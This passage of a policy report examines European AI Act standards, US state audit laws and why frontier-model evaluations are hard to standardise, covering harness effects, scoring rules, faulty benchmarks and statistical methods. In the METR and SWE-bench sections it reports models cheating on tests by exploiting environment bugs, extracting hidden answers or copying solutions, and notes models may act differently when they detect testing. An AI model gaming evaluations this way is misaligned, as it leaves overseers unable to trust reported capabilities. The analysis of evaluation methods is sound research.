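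National bodies could still vote a draft down under the October measures, so the Europeans did not entirely abandon consensus. ISO and IEC committees can also skip their final ballot after a successful enquiry. The more serious problem is that valid comments could be left for the next edition. Normally, a well-founded objection can change the text before anybody relies on it, but under these measures a company could gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with a known fault that JTC 21 planned to fix later. The working groups also lost much of their control over the six drafts, and a national body that disliked a draft had to either accept the whole text or delay it further.

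The clearest damage was to relations with the international bodies. CEN and CENELEC often develop a standard in parallel with ISO and IEC so that Europe and the rest of the world have the same text. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the ISO/IEC committee on AI refused to do this for two standards needed for the AI Act after the Europeans suspended their usual process. The United States and other countries opposed European leadership of the work. Brown notes that some experts already resented that European national bodies vote in both systems, while countries outside Europe have no vote on European standards that affect their exporters. Companies may now have to follow two different documents on the same subject.

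#### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 is unusually large. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* refers to hundreds of experts from 35 countries. About 200 people registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

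It is harder to find out whom these experts represent. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the European Commission says it holds no official statistics. The task group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

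Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large companies dominate the work. The survey doesn't establish whether this is true. The Commission gave no response rate, a head count can't show who writes most of the text, and the "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. The campaign group wants such consultants to disclose their interests. The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central part, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

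Smaller interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The EU also helps pay for such organisations to take part. On average it gives the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, although these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI.

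The Commission also has a strong interest in the standards, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They advise on what the law requires and review drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. *European standardization in flux*, a peer-reviewed study by Hennessy and Mügge, concludes that the EU has intervened in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights, and that this could damage the legitimacy of European standards. The study relies partly on off-the-record conversations that readers can't check. The Commission does have a good reason to be involved early, because it can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't fit the Act, which would waste years of the committee's work.

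### What was ready by December 2026

Only one standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, appears to have been published and cited by December 2026. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates its approval to June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

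Two other important drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity draft *prEN 18282*, listed in iTeh Standards' online catalogue.

| Document | Subject | Enquiry began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | Published in July and cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Draft, no publication known |
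| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Draft, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |

EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to its citation. It entered enquiry almost 30 months in, according to the date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, so skipping the formal vote could shorten only the last part of the process. The standard is also weak evidence of how well the small drafting group worked, because CEN and CENELEC were already preparing it for enquiry when they set up the group to rescue the most delayed drafts.

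It isn't surprising that the quality management standard, EN 18286, came first, because a committee can describe good record-keeping without deciding how to measure whether a hiring system is robust. EN 18286 is a process standard that covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The Commission has also asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, where its review criteria will be harder to satisfy. Reviewers check that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product and not the competence of the company.

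#### The Omnibus

EU legislators eventually changed the AI Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its stated reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

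The start date of the duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The postponement spares companies from guessing what the standards will require, but people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the Act's protection. The precedent also gives any company that would prefer no rules an incentive to delay standards, because legislators may respond by postponing the rules. There is no evidence that anybody delayed JTC 21 for this reason.

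When a harmonised standard is late or inadequate, the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which likewise create a presumption of conformity. Under a recital of the Act (Springlex, 2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any common specifications, though it might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would avoid another round of committee negotiations, but the officials writing them would face the same lack of established methods.

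The Omnibus will also create more work for the standards bodies. Legislators want further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety laws. These should build on the harmonised standards already cited for the AI Act, of which there is only one so far.

### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

These standards are for high-risk systems, which the Act defines by what people use them for. None of them deals with the evaluation of frontier models. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has to meet the high-risk requirements for the tool, but the model's developer comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI.

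The strictest of those rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, but no European standard defines the protocols.

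The two parts of this requirement are hard to meet together. A provider that wants to run a new and better test may have no standard to cite, and if it waits for one, the test may be out of date by the time the standard is published.

The Act provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Article 40, as set out in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to issue requests covering all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 request, *Standardisation request AI Act*, is about high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have issued one for general-purpose models by December 2026. If it issued one now and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would be cited in spring 2030.

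Until then, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. They missed the Act's deadline of May 2025 but still worked much faster than JTC 21, mainly because they could decide how to handle objections and didn't need national bodies to approve the text.

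A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security has to write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It has to evaluate its models, try to bring out their full capabilities during tests, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. The evaluations should be valid and reproducible. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

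Like NIST's AI 800-2, the Code is closer to a process standard than to a test specification. It lists possible methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of human uplift, but doesn't fix the tasks or the pass mark, so results from different signatories can be as hard to compare as those produced under AI 800-2.

Signing the Code also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission. Most leading Western developers signed, though xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

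### State laws in the United States

California and New York started by requiring developers of frontier models to publish their own safety plans. More recent US state laws deal with outside checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these newer laws. Kalkar and her colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI independently, so they have an interest in how the market for such evaluations develops.

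| Law | Whom it covers | Provisions on standards or audits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developers explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published framework much like California's | In force from January 2027 |
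| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to become state-designated verifiers | Applicants show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Designation by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual audits by "competent" and "financially independent" auditors | From 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to standards, but not to adopt any particular one. The law can therefore operate before the standards exist, which avoids the European problem, but it also demands less. If a developer said it follows NIST's draft guidelines and its own testing methods, a regulator would struggle to show that this was a poor choice. The state can still penalise a developer for failing to follow its own published framework. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53. Neither law requires an annual independent audit.

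SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets California's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, or IVOs, to assess AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois has the stronger requirement, because large frontier developers will have to undergo audits of catastrophic risk every year. But the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies as an auditor. A developer in Illinois might choose an organisation designated in California, which would at least show that a public agency had looked at the organisation's methods. The Illinois law doesn't require this, however, and the agency's approval of an auditor wouldn't mean there was agreement on what the auditor should test.

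A Connecticut law of May 2026 connects verification with civil liability. It creates a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, which assess systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This could encourage companies to seek verification without requiring it, but if the standard is weak, a company could pass easily and then use the result against somebody its system had harmed.

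According to Kalkar and colleagues, the drafters of many of these laws and bills recognised that standards were missing, both for AI systems and for the organisations that assess them, and referred instead to existing guidance from federal, state, international and academic sources. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months and ask NIST's testing centre to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The federal government would then have the same scheduling problem as the EU, unless the assessments started only after the centre had finished.

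### What an auditor can check today

An auditor needs criteria to judge the evidence against. For high-risk AI systems in Europe, EN 18286 now provides those criteria for quality management. The auditor can check, for example, whether the company has the records and procedures that the standard's clauses require.

For a frontier model, the most specific audit criteria are usually the developer's own promises. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every major model for cyberattack skills before release and to add safeguards if the score is above a set threshold. An auditor can check the date of the test, the version of the model, the logs and the score. If the score was above the threshold, the auditor can also check that the safeguards were in place. These checks can catch a developer that skipped a test or released a different version from the one it tested.

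It is much harder to judge whether the test was good enough. The tasks may have been too easy, or the developer may have given the model too few attempts. NIST's draft AI 800-2 can help the auditor ask about such choices, and the Code of Practice sets out some general qualities an evaluation should have, but neither sets a minimum number of attempts or a level of difficulty. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and a developer that made vague promises would pass more easily than one that made demanding and precise ones.

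Auditors may also not see enough evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have given evaluators very little time and limited access to information about the models. They want auditors to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer can't improve its result by withholding documents. They also propose that auditors record a plan before testing begins and limit each finding to the version and use they examined. Auditors could follow these rules before anyone agrees on a particular test. An Ohio bill would deal with changing methods in another way, by letting the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

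Illinois' first audits are due in 2028. If their new time limit applies, ISO and IEC have until April of that year just to bring their planned guidance on red-teaming to its final ballot, so the first auditors may have to start without it.

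## Why frontier models are hard to measure in a standard way

Auditors can't judge whether a developer tested its model well enough until people agree on what makes a test good. To put a test into a standard, a committee needs a definition of the property being tested, so that different testers look for the same thing, and a procedure that others can repeat with the same result. Testers must also know how uncertain the result is, and the result must carry over to the uses people care about.

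The boiling point of water meets all four conditions. Physicists define it as the temperature at which the water's vapour pressure equals the pressure around it. Anyone with pure water, a barometer and a calibrated thermometer can measure it, and the thermometer's certificate states its margin of error. The result varies with altitude, from about 100°C at sea level to about 93°C at 2,000 metres, but physicists know how boiling point changes with pressure and can convert one result into the other.

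School tests are a closer comparison, because ability is harder to define than temperature. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on tests for US schools, sets two goals. Students of the same ability should get the same result whichever questions they answer, and the uncertainty in that result should be small enough for making decisions about their education.

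Frontier evaluations are much less standardized than either example. When NIST released its draft AI 800-2, it said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show what goes wrong without them.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

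With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
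|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. At maximum effort, the run cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter, which also produced the higher scores.

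Both scores are valid because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which is probably closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own code. It advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

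Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening summary. Many reports compared it with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8% but well short of a perfect score.

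The Stanford AIMS Lab, which has written teaching material on AI measurement, recommends evaluating the model and its harness as one system, because an evaluator who tries to estimate the model's ability alone is partly measuring the harness. The advice is sensible, but it makes results less useful to anyone who plans to use the model with different software.

Nobody has a formula for converting a score from one harness to another, whereas the effect of altitude on the boiling point of water is known. The table suggests that a simple formula won't work. The gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points for the same model on the same games, and with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

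### One set of attempts, three scores

A harness affects what a model does during a test. Evaluators can also get very different results from the same attempts, depending on how they count those attempts.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may finish them much faster.

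Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
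|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to almost six years of full-time work.

Each rule has some justification. Counting the attempt as a failure makes sense because a model that takes the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but the estimate will be too low if the model could have solved it honestly. Someone worried about a model breaking through security controls might want to count a successful exploit as evidence of ability. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, even though this rule seems neutral.

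METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

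A standard could require everyone to count cheating as failure. Laboratories would then score results in the same way, but the results might still not be comparable. A model that cheats often would look less capable than an equally able model that doesn't, and METR believes that the prompts in the harness and a task's exact wording can affect how often models cheat. Evaluators would also have to detect the cheating and agree on what counts as cheating.

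### Faulty and leaked tests

Coding should be one of the easier abilities to test, because a computer can run a model's program and check whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden automated tests then check the result.

Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI produced a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Many developers then used this version to report their models' progress.

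In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

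That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so there was almost no room left to measure real progress.

OpenAI also found that the problems had leaked into training data. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce word for word the original solution or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

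The faults lower scores and the leaks raise them, so nobody can tell from the total score how well a model writes code. Two models may reach the same score in different ways.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

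The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most about 70%, so the leading model must have passed many broken ones. It could do so because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. Models may also have found answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

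OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. But it had helped create one and recommended the other, and in both cases it published evidence against its own earlier advice. A more important limitation is that its engineers examined only the SWE-bench Verified problems that a model often failed. They were unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, so the true number of faulty problems may be higher.

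Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which is more checking than most benchmarks get, but many faults still got through. That is worrying for a standards committee. A standard that named this benchmark would have given official backing to a test that rejected correct work.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions may measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, screening by a language model and manual checks reduced these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

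Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. Among the findings:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example.
- 61.2% measured something made up of several abilities, such as an agent's general competence.
- Less than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
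- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score therefore won't predict how well it handles larger numbers, even though the benchmark appears to test mathematics in general.

The review's exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential tests of frontier models. But these limits are unlikely to explain the low figure for statistical testing, since reviewers can easily see whether a paper reports uncertainty.

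The team turned its findings into eight recommendations with a checklist, which includes defining the property being measured, checking for leaked questions and analysing models' errors. Because the checklist prescribes no particular test, a committee could use much of it in a process standard.

Reading a benchmark's paper shows whether its writers considered validity, but not whether the benchmark works. To test that, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and ranked the models on each one. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, their rankings should be similar to each other and less similar to the ranking from a reasoning benchmark.

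Many benchmarks failed this check. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as two benchmarks of the same capability did. In some cases, the format of the questions affected the results more than the concept being tested.

The rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark companies report for new commercial models. A company could therefore improve its reported bias score by releasing a model that reasons better.

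"Safety" and "bias" each cover many different things, and two good tests of different aspects may well give conflicting results, so these results don't prove that any one benchmark is invalid. But a standard that required developers to "test for bias" would let each one choose the benchmark on which its model does best, unless the committee defined the kind of bias much more narrowly.

### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

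Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, makes the point that someone who reads that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly rarely cares about those particular questions. They want to know how the model would do on others. NIST's report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with the statistical side of this problem. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse:

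- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

#### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. Every run gives the same score, so the model's benchmark accuracy is 70% with no uncertainty.

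Now suppose the 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger set. Another sample might contain more or fewer questions the model can solve. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, gives the simple rule for estimating this uncertainty, which is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √n, where n is the number of questions. With 70 ones and 30 zeros, the standard deviation is about √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The generalized accuracy could therefore plausibly be between 61% and 79%.

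Running the same 100 questions again doesn't narrow this range, because the model will solve the same 70. The evaluator would need 400 questions to halve the standard error and about 2,100 to reduce it to one point.

Repeated runs do help with a model like the erratic agent described earlier, which has a 70% chance of solving each question on every attempt. If the evaluator runs every question K times, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is

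B/n + W/(nK)

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts, because the questions are fixed. The model that always solves the same 70 questions has B = 0.21 and W = 0, while the erratic one has B = 0 and W = 0.21. This gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

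| | Always the same 70 | 70% chance on each question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 | 4.6 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 5 runs | 0 | 2.0 |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Generalized accuracy, 5 runs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Readers can tell which column applies only if the evaluator reports how much each question's results vary between runs, as the researchers at Princeton University recommended.

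The distinction also matters when an evaluator compares models. Suppose a second model always solves 75 of the 100 questions. It is certainly better on this benchmark. If it solves the same 70 as the first model plus five more, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the five-point lead is reasonable evidence that it is also better on the wider set. But if it solves 15 that the first model can't and fails 10 that the first model can, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the lead. Readers can calculate the standard error only if the evaluator publishes the results for each question.

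#### The mixed model in symbols

The simple rule uses each model's results separately. Keller and colleagues also show how to analyse several models together with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a basic version, Yᵢⱼₖ is 1 if AI model i answers question j correctly on attempt k, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Yᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

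log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ + uⱼ

uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

pᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly. The second line converts this probability into log-odds, which can take any value, and splits them into three parts. α is a common starting level, βᵢ reflects the AI model's ability, and uⱼ reflects how easy the question is. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed number βᵢ for each AI model but treats the values of uⱼ as random draws from a normal distribution. The spread of that distribution, σ, shows how much the questions differ in difficulty.

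An AI model with α + βᵢ = 0.85 has a 70% chance of success on a typical question, where uⱼ = 0. Its chance falls to 24% on a hard question with uⱼ = −2 and rises to 95% on an easy one with uⱼ = 2. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is the average over the whole distribution of uⱼ. If σ = 2, the model's generalized accuracy is about 63%, which is lower than its chance on a typical question because hard questions pull the average down more than easy ones raise it.

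NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. It produced estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. However, it requires more assumptions. The basic version above, for instance, assumes that the same questions are hard for all AI models. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

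The analysis can also reveal oddities in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the questions were for the models and how hard the question writers had thought they were. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic questions, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic question.

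Evaluators still have to decide what their results should generalise to. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated the same prompts under several conditions and gave each prompt its own random term. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked language models a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers and gave each paper a random term instead, so its results can carry over to similar papers but not to different questions. A test standard could at least require evaluators to state this choice.

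All these calculations depend on the questions being a fair sample of the wider set. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions. The 4.6 points in the example also do not account for leaked answers, faulty tests or the choice of harness. An evaluator could have calculated a correct confidence interval for Astra's 62.7% and still had no warning of the 99.9%.

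### Whether frontier models have stable properties to measure

Frontier models still have stable properties that a standard can test, as long as the test conditions are specified. Water's boiling point likewise depends on the pressure. An evaluator can measure how often a particular version of a model, in a particular harness and with particular settings, succeeds on a defined set of tasks. When ARC Prize kept the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference far too large to dismiss as noise.

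Many of the scores also seem to reflect something general about a model. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. This makes it harder to measure safety separately, but it also suggests that models have lasting differences in ability.

Much of the confusion in these cases came from poor reporting, which is fairly easy to fix. ARC Prize has decided to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses, and METR gave all three of its estimates. If a standard had required evaluators to name the harness, effort level and scoring rule next to every score, fewer people would have compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

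Leaks need a different remedy, such as the sequestered data in NIST's testbed programme. But hiding the questions doesn't fix their faults, so a hidden benchmark needs independent reviewers with access to it. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. Hidden data also won't stop a model from finding the answer inside the test environment, as Sol did.

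Statistics can account for chance variation between runs and, if the sampling is sound, between questions, but data can't settle what "harmless" should mean. A committee can choose a definition, but people with different values may reject it, and measuring it precisely won't change their minds.

Evaluators also can't measure the upper limit of a model's ability. A test measures what the model did with one harness and one budget, and someone may build a better harness a month later. This hardly matters for ordinary products, because customers care about what the model does for them now, but it matters a great deal for dangerous abilities, where a regulator wants to know the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. A standard can require evaluators to make a serious effort and record what they tried, but failing to find an ability still doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

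Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and repeating the same test would not reveal the difference.

The requirement that results carry over to real use is still the least well met of the four. Without a way to convert scores from one set of conditions to another, a hospital or bank has to test the model again in its own software and on its own tasks. It also has to decide how well the model must perform. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person who checks its work, but not for doing the same work alone.

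## How fast standards are made and how fast tests go out of date

A standard could require evaluators to report the harness and the scoring rule, but it helps most if it comes out while people still use the tests it covers. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, thinks standards take too long. He cited ISO/IEC's AI risk management standard, which took four to five years, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Several well-known tests have gone out of date much faster.

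### How long tests and records last

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard math problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On the day Epoch announced it, in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25%, according to the forecasting site Manifold (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

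The first and last scores don't come from exactly the same problems, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier set. This access doesn't seem to explain the progress, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems OpenAI couldn't access and 25% of those it could, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

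ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and less than six months later Astra scored 99.9% on it with the Provider Adapter harness. Its score on the Standard harness was lower, which still left room to measure progress. But ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so human performance was already a weak basis for comparison.

These benchmarks aren't typical, because they became well known partly for how quickly models mastered them. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

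The best models lose their lead even sooner. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The latest change came on 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 to Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 19 November OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had caught up, as the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195*.

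METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, can keep rising after a benchmark with a maximum score has saturated. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of METR's November update, gives a doubling time of four months.

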